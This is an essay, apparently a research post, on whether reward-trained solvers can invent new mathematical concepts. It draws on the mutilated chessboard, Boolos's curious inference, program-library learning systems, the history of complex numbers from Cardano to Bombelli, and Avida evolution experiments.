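Thirty-one dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Each domino covers one light square and one dark one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other. A solver that can only place dominoes can't count the squares of each colour, however good it becomes at placing them.

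The bridges of Königsberg are another example. People had tried and failed to find a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, so every piece except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. All four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number, so no such walk was possible. The same count quickly answers the question for any other city.

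Seven bridges can be crossed in at most 5,040 orders, and a person could check them all by hand, so Asvin G. goes too far when he claims that no computation with routes could have answered the Königsberg bridge question. A computer can also check every arrangement of dominoes on a mutilated chessboard of ordinary size. The new concepts matter more as the problems grow. In 2001, Dantchev and Riis proved that resolution, the method of reasoning behind most programs that solve logical puzzles, needs exponentially many steps as the mutilated board gets larger. The proof by counting colours stays just as short. The cubic is a stricter example than either of his, because no formula using only real radicals gives the answer, so even an unlimited search through such formulas would fail.

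Whether a concept is explicit also depends on what the solver can already express. If we number the rows and columns of the board, a square's colour depends only on whether its two numbers add up to an even or an odd total. A prover that can represent whole numbers can already express this rule, but it is one of a vast number of possible definitions, and the difficulty is picking it out.

Asvin G. says that a language model's concepts stay fixed during a single episode of reasoning and that the model therefore can't take Euler's step. But a model can write a definition into its reasoning and use it a few lines later without any change to its network. His distinction describes what a model would have to find but doesn't rule out its finding it.

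### What a long run of failures can show

Asvin G. pictures a mathematician as someone who holds many statements with varying confidence and picks calculations that could change that confidence. If a special case works out, her confidence in a conjecture might rise from 50% to 95%, even though the answer to the calculation was fixed all along. Sometimes months of special cases and side questions hardly change her confidence in anything. He treats this lack of change as evidence that her vocabulary lacks the concept she needs.

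We can put numbers on this argument. Suppose a solver is 90% confident that its vocabulary is adequate, and believes that if so, each month of work has a 20% chance of producing the solution. After n months without success, Bayes' rule puts its confidence at

0.9 × 0.8^n / (0.9 × 0.8^n + 0.1).

The solver's confidence falls to about 49% after ten months of failure and 9% after twenty. But if the solver expects only a one-in-a-million chance of success per month, twenty months of failure leave its confidence at almost exactly 90%. Failure is informative only if the solver had good reason to expect success. For example, a thief who has tried a thousand settings of a twenty-dial lock has learned almost nothing about whether the lock can open.

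An algorithm like GRPO can't use this evidence, because a group of identical failures produces no update. A solver that tracked its expected success rate could use it before earning any reward, as a signal to stop searching and start looking for new definitions. But the signal wouldn't identify which definition is needed, or distinguish a lack of suitable definitions from a problem with no solution. On the chessboard, the right response to repeated failure is to suspect that no covering exists and look for a reason. That response would be wrong for the cubic, which has three real solutions.

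A solver can learn more from how its attempts fail than from how many fail. However someone places 30 dominoes on the mutilated board, the two leftover squares have the same colour. A solver that kept a record of these squares might notice that they are never neighbours, then that their row and column numbers follow a rule. A score of zero for each failed covering leaves out this information. Asvin G. says that mathematicians approach such cases with a general habit of looking for a quantity that never changes. The habit narrows the search, but the solver still has to find the particular quantity.

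### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the logician George Boolos published a small problem that shows how much a concept can save. It has five premises. Three of them define a function f on the positive whole numbers:

f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).

The other two say that 1 has some property D, and that whenever x has it, so does x + 1. The task is to prove that f(5, 5) has it. (Boolos writes an unspecified operation s where this version has "+ 1", and the premises don't mention numbers.)

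The obvious proof shows that 1 has the property, then 2, then 3, and so on up to f(5, 5), but f(5, 5) is far too large for this to be practical. The first row of the function doubles x, so f(1, x) = 2x, and the second gives powers of two, so f(2, x) = 2^x. The third gives towers of powers, so f(3, 4) = 2^(2^(2^2)) = 65,536. In the fourth row, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. A tower of only five twos already has 19,729 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

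Boolos proved that in a standard system of first-order logic, any proof of his "curious inference" must contain at least f(4, 4) symbols. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, quotes his conclusion that no conceivable creature or device could write such a proof down. First-order logic can make claims about all objects, but not about all properties of objects. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that lemmas don't help because first-order logic can't state the one needed, which is about properties.

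Second-order logic can, and there the proof takes a page or two. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, for every x in it, also contains x + 1. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof then has three steps:

1. The first row of f never leaves N. Its first value is 2, which is in N, and each later value is the one before it plus 2.
2. If row n never leaves N, neither does row n + 1. That row also starts at 2, and each later value comes from applying row n to the value before it, which is already in N.
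3. Repeating step 2 four times shows that row 5 never leaves N, so f(5, 5) is in N. The things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has property D, including f(5, 5).

The proof never calculates f(5, 5) and depends entirely on the notion of an inductive set, which the premises don't mention. In this sense, the notion is an intermediate concept like the square root of a negative number, except that a proof still exists in principle without it.

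Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave the problem to automated theorem provers for higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic. None could solve it unaided. The team then supplied two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for f(x, y) belonging to every inductive set. The prover E found a short proof in 13.8 seconds, and two others took 85.7 and 231 seconds. When the two definitions were combined into one, E took 0.2 seconds, but no other prover succeeded. The team was surprised that the provers found the lemmas themselves.

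So the provers had no trouble with the proof once they had the concept. Benzmüller and colleagues attribute the provers' failure to invent it to a design choice. To keep the search manageable, the provers avoid introducing statements that aren't already implicit in the problem, and this excludes the short proof. The team also doubts that finding the missing definitions requires genius. When a problem defines a function step by step, as this one does, a program could routinely define the matching inductive sets and check whether the function stays inside them. They planned to build this but hadn't yet. If it works, a person will still have supplied the general method, though not the particular concept.

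### The price of a larger vocabulary

Boolos designed his problem to be extreme, but ordinary mathematics also depends heavily on definitions. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, report that the longest proof in Lean's library Mathlib takes about 600 lines. Written with only Lean's basic terms, and with every repeated part copied out each time, it would take about 10^104. They compare this to writing the number one million, which takes seven digits but would take a million tally marks.

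Each definition also gives the solver one more thing to try at every step. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate the time to find a proof as roughly b^D for b choices at each of D steps, as with the combination lock. A useful concept lowers D but also raises b. With 10 choices per step and 20 steps, there are 10^20 possibilities. If adding one concept shortens the proof to 12 steps, the solver has 11 choices per step and about 3 × 10^12 possibilities, some 30 million times fewer. But if the solver had to add 90 concepts to get the useful one, it would have 100 choices per step and 10^24 possibilities, more than it started with. In this example, the solver breaks even at about 36 additions.

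A solver therefore can't define every possible concept and see which ones help, so it needs good judgement about which to add or which to try first. Judgement about which to try first is an implicit concept in Asvin G.'s sense, so the two kinds of concept depend on each other. Reward may be a good way to learn when to use a new concept, even if it can't produce one.

Barkeshli and colleagues also estimate how long it takes to find an abstraction. They speculate that when a solver searches a body of existing proofs for a recurring pattern, the time grows in proportion to the size of that body and exponentially with the size of the pattern. Large concepts would then be practically impossible to find all at once but easy to build in layers, each a small addition to the one below. Much of mathematics looks like this. For example, fractions are built from pairs of whole numbers, and the real numbers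 are built from sequences or sets of fractions.

### Leaps and compression

This account of search explains little about where a candidate concept comes from when no existing proof contains the pattern. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind and contributed to AlphaProof, argues that it comes from abduction, a kind of inference he says current language models lack. He follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in distinguishing abduction from deduction and induction. Deduction applies a known rule to a case and derives the result. Induction observes many cases and results and infers the rule. Abduction starts from a surprising result and guesses something that would explain it. The cubic is a good example of abduction. The formula requires the square root of a negative number even though the equation has ordinary solutions, so the solver has to guess what could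 reconcile the two.

Zahavy argues mainly against Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2008 theory that discovery is compression. On this theory, a scientist looks for the shortest program that reproduces the observations, and the pleasure of discovery reflects how quickly that program is getting shorter. A machine could in principle reward itself in the same way.

Zahavy's counterexample is Einstein's general relativity. When Einstein started work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost everything. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration, which was one of the basic assumptions of Newton's theory. The only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A program that learned by reducing its errors would have had almost no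 error to reduce. Deduction couldn't have supplied the new starting assumptions either, because a deduction has to begin from assumptions.

A defender of compression could answer that Einstein was compressing theories instead of data, since general relativity replaces separate accounts of gravity and inertia with one. Zahavy replies that the simplicity appeared only at the end. Einstein first tried equations he later abandoned and used far more complicated mathematics, while a program designed to find shorter descriptions might have kept Newton's theory and added a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. Cardano's method similarly raises the degree of the equation before lowering it. This is a good objection to using compression as a guide at every step, but it doesn't settle whether compression can be used to judge a finished theory. A search that allowed longer descriptions for a while might also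 still end at the shorter one.

Zahavy attributes the leap to physical imagination. Einstein pictured a man falling from a roof, realised that the man would feel no weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same thing. Zahavy proposes giving machines simulated worlds in which they can act and run such thought experiments. He accepts that a language model might derive the rest of the theory once it had Einstein's assumptions. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences, and says only that in mathematics the simulation would have to explore formal systems instead. So he describes the step that the cubic requires but doesn't provide a mechanism for it.

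Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that such leaps are neither deduction nor compression but deny that making them requires a body. Their example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in discrete amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy. By their account, Planck changed the theory because he couldn't accept this contradiction, and he didn't need to imagine any physical sensation. They also cite a reply to Zahavy in which Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations mostly by deduction, starting from quantum field theory.

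The Planck example counts against Zahavy's emphasis on the body, but it is a weak case against compression. Balani and Panda write that there was no dataset to compress, and elsewhere that the available data could already be fitted without discrete energies. But in October 1900 Planck had new measurements of long-wavelength radiation that contradicted the accepted formula, and he found a formula that fitted them before he looked for an explanation. Finding a short formula for the measurements, and then an assumption that explains it, is close to what Schmidhuber describes.

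Balani and Panda propose that a system will invent a new assumption only if its errors carry a physical penalty that grows as it keeps a bad rule. A language model uses as much energy on a wrong answer as on a right one. They cite measurements on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, whose accuracy fell from 100% on familiar physics problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones while the spread of its predictions hardly changed. This shows that the model doesn't detect when problems are beyond its ability, but Balani and Panda haven't tested whether penalizing errors would lead to better ideas. Pressure to drop a rule also doesn't indicate what should replace it, and on a problem scored only as right or wrong, every failure would carry the same penalty.

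### Programs that build their own libraries

Some working systems invent and reuse modest concepts. The best-known early one is DreamCoder, which Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. It learns to write short programs that solve given tasks by repeating three steps. First, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, with a neural network suggesting which functions to try. Then it looks for fragments that recur in the solutions, including fragments that match only after rewriting, and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions. Finally, it trains the neural network on its past solutions and on tasks it makes up from the library.

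DreamCoder can build concepts on top of one another. In tasks on lists of numbers, it learned a function that finds the largest element, then used it to build one that finds the nth largest. It sorted a list by taking the largest element, then the second largest, and so on. Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding the same sorting program with only the original functions would have taken more than 10^72 years. In another set of tasks, DreamCoder first built up its own operations on vectors, and after eight cycles it had solved 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities.

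Barkeshli and colleagues give a formula for deciding which fragments to keep, which comes from a faster successor called Stitch. The utility of an abstraction A is

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten with A),

where P is the collection of programs found so far and cost is roughly length. Suppose the collection has a total length of 100 and a fragment of length 10 occurs in it five times. If calling the new function costs 2, each use saves 8, so the rewritten collection has a length of 60, and the utility is 100 − 10 − 60 = 30. If the fragment occurs only once, the utility is 100 − 10 − 92 = −2, and the program discards it.

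Stitch finds abstractions of similar quality to DreamCoder's 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. LILO, which Grand and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines Stitch with a language model that proposes solutions and writes a name and description for each new function. The language model made better use of functions when it could read their purpose from their names. This gives some support to Asvin G.'s claim that explicit concepts are valuable partly because others can adopt them and combine them.

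The clearest result in theorem proving supports the view that reward alone isn't enough. Poesia and Goodman (2022) built a proof system called Peano and gave it problems from five sections of Khan Academy's beginners' algebra course. Existing reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve the harder problems. An agent that could also extract reusable sequences of steps from its own solutions eventually solved them all. It built up these sequences in an order similar to the course's, although it had seen the problems at random.

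The evidence from larger systems is less convincing. LEGO-Prover, by Wang and colleagues (2023), has a language model write proofs and store useful lemmas in a growing library. It collected more than 20,000 lemmas, and Wang and colleagues reported that the library raised its success rate on a standard set of competition problems from 47.1% to 50.4%. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si examined the system in 2025 and found no evidence that it directly reused the lemmas it had learned. When they gave the plain language model the same amount of computation, LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared. Extracting compound moves in the Andrews–Curtis puzzle also brought only a modest improvement. These results suggest that naming a pattern is much easier to automate than finding one that helps with the next problem.

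### Deciding which concepts to keep

These methods still need a standard for keeping a concept, and the one they use, compression, suits problems like the cubic poorly. Compression works on solutions the solver already has, so there is nothing to compress before the first success. After it, a concept that has helped solve only one problem tends to score below zero, like the fragment that occurs only once. The square root of a negative number would have scored poorly in Stitch until it had helped solve several equations.

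Library learning is also limited in the kind of concept it can produce. Every function in DreamCoder's library abbreviates some combination of the original functions, so any program that uses one could be written without it, at greater length. The concepts in Asvin G.'s examples can be defined in the same way. Colour depends on row and column numbers, and the number of bridges at a piece of land is a count. But no combination of operations on real numbers yields √−121. A program could define it only by introducing a new kind of object, such as a pair of real numbers with its own rule for multiplication, as William Rowan Hamilton did in the 1830s. That rule does not appear as a recurring fragment in any earlier real-number solution.

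Asvin G. suggests broader standards. A good concept packs more information into each step and works for a whole family of problems. It also breaks a hard problem into parts that the solver can check separately, lets people ask questions they couldn't ask before, and reveals structure that different fields share. Complex numbers do very well by these standards, but it took a long time to find that out, and someone deciding whether to keep √−121 when it first appeared couldn't have applied most of them.

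Barkeshli and colleagues describe a program, Fermat, that can introduce definitions and learns its own measure of which ones are interesting. But it learns that measure from rewards for reproducing results that people had to choose, so the measure reflects what they already found important. Barkeshli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows what a program should optimise when it creates abstractions, and that how to reward this step is an open research problem. The view that concepts come from something other than reward therefore explains how a candidate might arise, but a solver with many candidates still needs some kind of score to choose among them.

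### Trading concepts for computation

Machines might need fewer concepts than people do. Asvin G. argues that human mathematics relies so heavily on concepts because people calculate slowly and can keep only a few things in mind. A faster solver could search for longer and use fewer concepts. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by reducing the problem to 1,482 configurations, which took a computer over a thousand hours to check. A simpler proof from 1997 still needed 633 configurations. Many mathematicians disliked the first proof because nobody could check its main step by hand, but it settled the question.

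The mutilated chessboard is another example. In 2019, Heule, Kiesl and Biere found a short proof that doesn't use colour. It shows that certain arrangements of neighbouring dominoes can be swapped for others without affecting whether a covering exists, which lets a program ignore most of the possibilities. They describe this argument as much easier for a program to compute than the colouring. So an idea that people need to solve a problem quickly may not be the only one that works, and a test of machine invention that checks only for the human concept could miss a different solution.

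This trade has limits. In the four-colour proof, a computer could check the cases only after a human idea had reduced infinitely many maps to a finite list. The first-order search for Boolos's problem is too long for any physical computer. No amount of computation can express the roots of x³ − 3x − 1 = 0 in real radicals.

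## Whether the discoverers of complex numbers really worked without feedback

The Two-Board Problem's designer claims that observing real numbers gives an agent "zero information" about the step it needs, and that the steps in between yield no feedback. The four views first disagree over this claim. If the designer is right, an agent has to search blindly, and the argument from cost is hard to answer. If an agent can check its work before the end, it can use those checks to make its own feedback, and perhaps to suspect that it lacks a concept. The letters and books of Cardano and his successors show that they had several kinds of feedback, although Cardano didn't take the decisive step even with most of it available to him.

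### Cardano's thirty years with the irreducible case

On 4 August 1539, Cardano wrote to Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher who had given him the rule for the cubic a few months earlier. In the letter, quoted by Gavagna (2014) in *Radices Sophisticae, Racines Imaginaires*, Cardano asks about equations x³ = px + q in which the cube of p/3 exceeds the square of q/2 (the irreducible case), and complains that he can't make them "follow the equation". Tartaglia replied three days later that Cardano's way of proceeding was entirely false. If Tartaglia meant the formula itself, he was wrong, and a learner that trusted his feedback would have dropped a correct method.

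Cardano found the obstacle within months. He could find it because the rule worked on other cubics but failed on these, and that difference was already a kind of feedback.

Cardano's *Ars Magna* of 1545 does contain a calculation with the square root of a negative number, but in a quadratic problem, which is to divide 10 into two parts whose product is 40. Cardano calls this impossible (the largest product two such parts can have is 25), then solves it anyway and gets 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15. Multiplying them gives 25 − (−15) = 40. A Latin remark he makes during the calculation is ambiguous. The MAA article lists "putting aside mental tortures" as one translation, and in another, the cross-multiples cancel out.

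The check shows that applying the ordinary rules to an undefined quantity can give the right number. But nobody could confirm the result any other way, because the problem has no solution in real numbers. Cardano thought such numbers useless, according to *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond* (2019).

Sherry and Katz (2013), in *Infinitesimals, Imaginaries, Ideals, and Fictions*, note that in his treatment of cubics he restricted the formula to cases where they don't arise, presumably because he had no idea how to take their cube roots. For the remaining cases, he referred readers to what he called the "aliza problem", and in 1570 he published a book about it, *De regula aliza*. Confalonieri (2013), in *The telling of the unattainable attempt to avoid the casus irreducibilis*, explains that "aliza" probably comes from a Greek word meaning "unsolvable". She reads the book as an attempt to get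 around the irreducible case. The theorem of 1843 shows that this attempt could not succeed.

In the same book, Cardano attacked the rule that minus times minus gives plus. If the product were negative, −3 would be a square root of −9 and the obstacle would disappear. But ordinary arithmetic rules this out. (5 − 2)(5 − 2) is 3 × 3, or 9, and multiplying it out gives 25 − 10 − 10 plus the product of −2 and −2, so that product must be +4. A solver can therefore test a proposed rule against arithmetic it already trusts, without solving any cubics.

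Cardano knew that 4 solves x³ = 15x + 4, had a formula that worked for other cubics, and could check any answer by substitution. After three decades he was still looking for a way to avoid the square roots of negative numbers that the formula produced here. This suggests that feedback along the way is not enough by itself, because he could not tell from it which of his assumptions to give up.

### What Bombelli could check

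Rafael Bombelli, an engineer from Bologna, took the step in his *Algebra* of 1572. He worked on x³ = 15x + 4, where the formula gives

∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

Sherry and Katz write that the equation puzzled him because he knew its solutions were real. He resolved this by supposing that the two cube roots are conjugates, with the forms a + b√−1 and a − b√−1, so that the imaginary parts cancel when the roots are added.

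Someone who knows the answer can then work backwards. The two roots must add up to 4, so a is 2, and the condition on their product then makes b equal to 1. Cubing 2 + √−1 confirms the guess without using the original equation, and substituting 4 into the equation confirms the whole derivation. Bombelli could have made all of these checks, whether or not he found a and b in this order, so feedback was available at several intermediate steps.

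The cubing check works for other numbers too. Gavagna reports that Bombelli had a procedure for such cube roots, and that it turned ∛(52 + √−2209) into 4 + √−1. Cubing a candidate takes only a minute, so this part of the discovery is a short search in which every guess can be checked.

Before Bombelli could cube expressions containing the new quantities, he needed rules for multiplying them. He called +√−1 *più di meno*, "plus of minus", and −√−1 *meno di meno*, "minus of minus". *A brief tour through the history of complex numbers* (2019) describes his eight rules. Under one of them, *più di meno* times *più di meno* makes *meno*, or √−1 · √−1 = −1 in modern notation. MacTutor's *Rafael Bombelli* points out that he had first written down how to calculate with negative numbers. The new rules have the same pattern, which fits the coverage view rather well, because the old algebra makes the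 right rules fairly likely once someone is willing to write the symbol down and keep going.

La Nave's *Bombelli and L'Algebra* compares the published book with a manuscript version from 1550, in which Bombelli doesn't yet believe that these roots are numbers. By his own account, he too had thought them "more sophistic than real" until he found a geometric proof ("in lines").

One of Bombelli's geometrical examples is x³ = 6x + 4. The formula requires √−4, but the construction uses only lengths. Bombelli drew lines of length 1, x and x², and adjusted them by sliding a carpenter's square until two lengths matched and a rectangle of area x³ equalled one of area 6x + 4. He defended this method by pointing out that the ancients had also needed instruments to double a cube. The construction shows that the equation has a positive solution but gives no evidence about whether arithmetic with √−1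 is sound, so even his favourite confirmation was feedback only on the answer.

The same equation shows how feedback can mislead. The simple cube roots, −1 + √−1 and −1 − √−1, add up to −2, which is a correct solution. But many mathematicians of the time called negative solutions false, so a verifier built to sixteenth-century standards might have given a correct derivation a score of zero. The positive solution, 1 + √3, comes from a less obvious pair of cube roots. When Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz studied Bombelli's book a century later, he remarked that Bombelli hadn't understood that the formula could produce a negative solution.

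Bombelli was also stuck on an equation of the kind that nobody can guess. In a problem that he left unpublished, he asks for the side of a regular nine-sided polygon in a circle of diameter √192. The side x satisfies

x³ + 576 = 144x,

which has three real solutions, none of them rational. Bombelli wrote that he considered the question impossible until someone found a general way to solve equations of this type. He may have written this before he accepted the new numbers, but accepting them wouldn't have given him a tidy cube root, because there isn't one. His documented successes with √−1 come from equations where he could find the answer in another way.

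### Numerical evidence for the formula

For x³ − 3x − 1 = 0, a solver can still check Cardano's formula with decimals. Write s for √(−3/4), so that u³ = 1/2 + s and v³ = 1/2 − s, and try

u = 0.9397 + 0.3949s and v = 0.9397 − 0.3949s.

One can do this calculation without knowing what s is, by replacing s² with −3/4. Multiplying out u³ this way gives 0.500 + 1.000s to three decimal places, and uv comes to 1.000, as it should. The sum u + v is about 1.879. Its cube is about 6.634, compared with 6.637 for 3x + 1, and with more decimals both come to 6.63816.

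In modern terms, u is cos 20° + i sin 20° and v is its conjugate, cos 20° − i sin 20°, so their sum is 2cos 20°.

The strange terms cancel in u³ + v³, as the Two-Board designer stresses, and they also cancel in the sum of the decimal values of u and v. But in the radical formula for x,

∛(1/2 + s) + ∛(1/2 − s),

each s sits inside its own cube root, where the other can't reach it. Getting it out means finding the number 0.9397, which is half the answer, and by the impossibility theorem no expression in real radicals equals that number. An agent that learned from tidy cases like x³ = 15x + 4 to expect √−1 to disappear would be looking for something that doesn't exist here.

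A solver could also notice something odd without using √−1, by tracking the largest solution of x³ = 3x + q as q gets smaller.

| q | Quantity under the square root in the formula | Largest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5/4 | 2.104 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −3/4 | 1.879 |
| 0 | −1 | 1.732 |

The formula requires the square root of a negative number as soon as q drops below 2, but the solution keeps shrinking smoothly. This suggests that the fault is in the notation, not the equation. "Zero information" is therefore too strong, because the table gives evidence that something is missing while using only real numbers. Asvin G. thinks mathematicians react to this kind of signal. However, the table doesn't show that the missing thing is a number whose square is −1.

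Leibniz later found a stronger check than Bombelli's, which had confirmed particular solutions one at a time. In work from the 1670s that Sherry and Katz describe, Leibniz gave a general algebraic proof that Cardano's formula satisfies the equation whatever the sign of the quantity under the root. The expansion of (u + v)³ is the same whether or not u is real. A solver who first accepts that the ordinary rules of algebra apply to imaginary quantities can therefore be confident in the formula for x³ − 3x − 1 = 0 without knowing any of the equation's solutions.

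### Viète's solution with triangles

François Viète, a French lawyer and mathematician, reached the same solutions without any of this. His method appeared in 1615, twelve years after his death, and Nickalls (2006), in *Viète, Descartes and the cubic equation*, gives the original text with a translation. In modern letters, it solves x³ = px + q, with p and q positive, as follows:

1. Draw a right-angled triangle with a hypotenuse of √(p/3) and a base of 3q/(2p).
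2. Take the angle between its base and its hypotenuse and divide it by three.
3. Draw a second right-angled triangle with the same hypotenuse and the smaller angle. Twice its base is a solution.

The printed example is x³ = 300x + 432. The hypotenuse is 10 and the first base is 2.16. The second base is 9, so x = 18. This is correct, since 18³ = 5,832 = 5,400 + 432. For x³ = 3x + 1, the hypotenuse is 1 and the first base is 1/2. The angles are therefore 60° and 20°, and the solution is again 2cos 20°.

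The first triangle exists only if its base is shorter than its hypotenuse, so 3q/(2p) must be less than √(p/3). Squaring and rearranging gives q²/4 < p³/27, which is the condition for the irreducible case. Viète's triangles therefore work exactly when Cardano's formula requires square roots of negative numbers. Together, the two methods solve every equation of this form using only real numbers.

Viète drew on his own earlier work on how the chord of a multiple of an arc depends on the chord of the arc itself. He recognised the cubic in the formula for three times an arc. None of this required him to accept an undefined object.

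The designer says that the scratchpad, and with it √−1, is the only way to the reward. This is true only if the rules allow radicals but not cosines, a distinction that is largely conventional. René Descartes, who developed Viète's method in 1637, saw little difference between the two. He remarked that a special symbol for the chords these cosines describe would make the solutions more concise, just as ∛ stands for the side of a cube. If mathematicians had adopted one, "2cos 20°" might look as much like a finished answer as "∛2" does. Both have to be approximated to get decimals.

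A designer may require radicals, as mathematicians did for centuries, but an agent that invented the cosine instead would then fail the test.

### How long the discovery took

The designer says a general solution came 1,800 years after the problem was first stated. That is about right if we count from Archimedes, who solved a particular cubic with conic sections in the third century BC (Talmadge, 2018), to the *Ars Magna*. Counting from the Greek problem of doubling a cube, which amounts to solving x³ = 2, would add about two centuries.

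For nearly all of that time, though, mathematicians were missing a formula in which √−1 could appear, rather than √−1 itself. In 1494 Luca Pacioli, the author of a standard handbook, wrote that algebra had no general rule for equations combining a cube, an unknown and a number. He said people solved particular cases by trial and error, and compared the problem to squaring the circle. Mathematicians spent much less time on the undefined step itself.

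| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Archimedes' cubic, about 225 BC | Cardano's *Ars Magna*, 1545 | about 1,770 |
| Cardano's question to Tartaglia, 1539 | Bombelli's *Algebra*, 1572 | 33 |
| Bombelli's *Algebra*, 1572 | Caspar Wessel's geometric account, 1799 | 227 |
| Bombelli's *Algebra*, 1572 | Carl Friedrich Gauss's public defence, 1831 | 259 |

After 1572, mathematicians took a long time to settle what the new quantities were. *From False Roots to Phasors* (2026) credits Bombelli with making them calculable without settling their nature. Albert Girard, a mathematician working in the Netherlands, wrote in 1629 that "impossible" solutions made the general rule certain, showed that there were no other solutions, and were useful. Descartes called them "imaginary" and observed that one can imagine three solutions to x³ − 6x² + 13x − 10 = 0 but that only one of them, 2, is real. Later in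 the seventeenth century, John Wallis looked for a geometrical model and argued that these numbers were neither useless nor absurd.

Wessel, a surveyor, presented a satisfactory model of complex numbers to the Danish academy in 1797. Jean-Robert Argand, an amateur mathematician in Paris, published the same idea independently in 1806. Both treated complex numbers as points or directed lines in a plane, where multiplying by i is a quarter-turn. Two quarter-turns make a half-turn, which sends 1 to −1, so i² = −1 has a geometric meaning. Gauss, the leading mathematician of the time, avoided imaginary numbers in his thesis of 1799 even though, according to *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond*, he already had a concrete picture of them. He did not defend that picture publicly until 1831.

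During those two centuries, mathematicians could work with imaginary numbers because they had what Sherry and Katz call an "independent check". Whenever a calculation ended in a real number, they could test that number in the original problem. The Two-Board Problem also rewards a real number that passes such a test, and it doesn't require an explanation of what i is. The relevant human achievement is therefore Bombelli's, and the delay is closer to 33 years than to 1,800. Even 33 years is a loose measure, because only a few people were working on the question, and only part of the time.

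### A test with these aids removed

A test designer can reply that the history is irrelevant, because the test can exclude whatever helped Cardano and Bombelli. It could use only cubics without rational solutions, so that no agent knows an answer in advance, and leave out the easier cubics on which the formula works with real numbers. It could also ban geometry, along with the cosines and decimal answers that it has to exclude anyway.

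The numerical check is harder to exclude. The Real board checks a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. Substituting 1.879 leaves about −0.003 and substituting 1.88 leaves about 0.005, so the agent can tell that a solution lies between them. To prevent this, the designer would have to stop the agent from trying rational values, which changes the algebra it is allowed to do, or make the board report only "right" or "wrong", which hides how close an attempt came. Either way, the lack of feedback would come from the designer's rules and not from the mathematics.

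A test without these aids is legitimate, and it would measure whether an agent can find a concept using only its prior knowledge and blind search. But no person is known to have passed it. The designer argues that a computable method must exist because Cardano and his successors succeeded. They had the aids, however, so their success doesn't show that the test can be passed. For the same reason, failing it would not show that an agent had done worse than Bombelli.

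A fairer comparison would let the agent keep the aids. It could practise on cubics that need only real numbers and on irreducible-case cubics with a whole-number solution, such as x³ = 15x + 4, and then be scored only on x³ − 3x − 1 = 0. The practice equations would come with their solutions, so the agent would have no incentive to guess them. Bombelli, who worked on the nine-sided polygon, never got that far in his surviving writings. Leibniz did about a hundred years later, with a proof that didn't depend on knowing the answer.

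## Whether partial progress can be scored before the first success

Bombelli could check a cube root by cubing it, long before he had solved the whole equation. An artificial agent learns from such a check only if the check affects its reward, and on the hardest problems the check must affect the reward while every attempt at the whole problem still fails. Three experiments bear directly on whether this can work. One evolved computer programs, and the other two trained language models with a zero or near-zero chance of success.

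### Evolving programs in Avida

Avida is a software platform in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for running time. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how a complex ability can evolve from simpler ones.

Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Every run began with 3,600 copies of one hand-written ancestor with 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Copying sometimes changes, drops or adds an instruction, so about one in five copies of the ancestor contains a mistake. Each new program overwrites a neighbour or its own parent, which keeps the population at 3,600 and lets faster copiers take over.

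A program that computes a logic function on 32-digit strings of ones and zeros gets more running time, so it copies itself sooner. The hardest function in the experiment, EQU ("equals"), compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. An output with even one wrong digit earns no reward. The only logic instruction is *nand*, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five *nand* operations, plus other instructions to move the strings around. The shortest version the team could write by hand had 19 instructions.

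In the main environment, eight simpler functions also earned a reward. A function that needs at least n *nand* operations multiplied the program's speed by 2^n, so the easiest ones doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. Of 50 populations in this environment, 23 evolved EQU. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it. If the simpler rewards made no difference, a difference this large would occur by chance about four times in a billion.

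The populations without simpler rewards each tested more programs than those in the main environment, about 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million, because their programs tended to be shorter and to copy themselves faster. Both numbers are tiny compared with the 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of the ancestor's length.

No single simpler function was essential. Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions in every possible combination, which gave 36 environments, and ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%). It evolved in 46% of populations when all eight functions earned rewards, but the difference could be due to chance.

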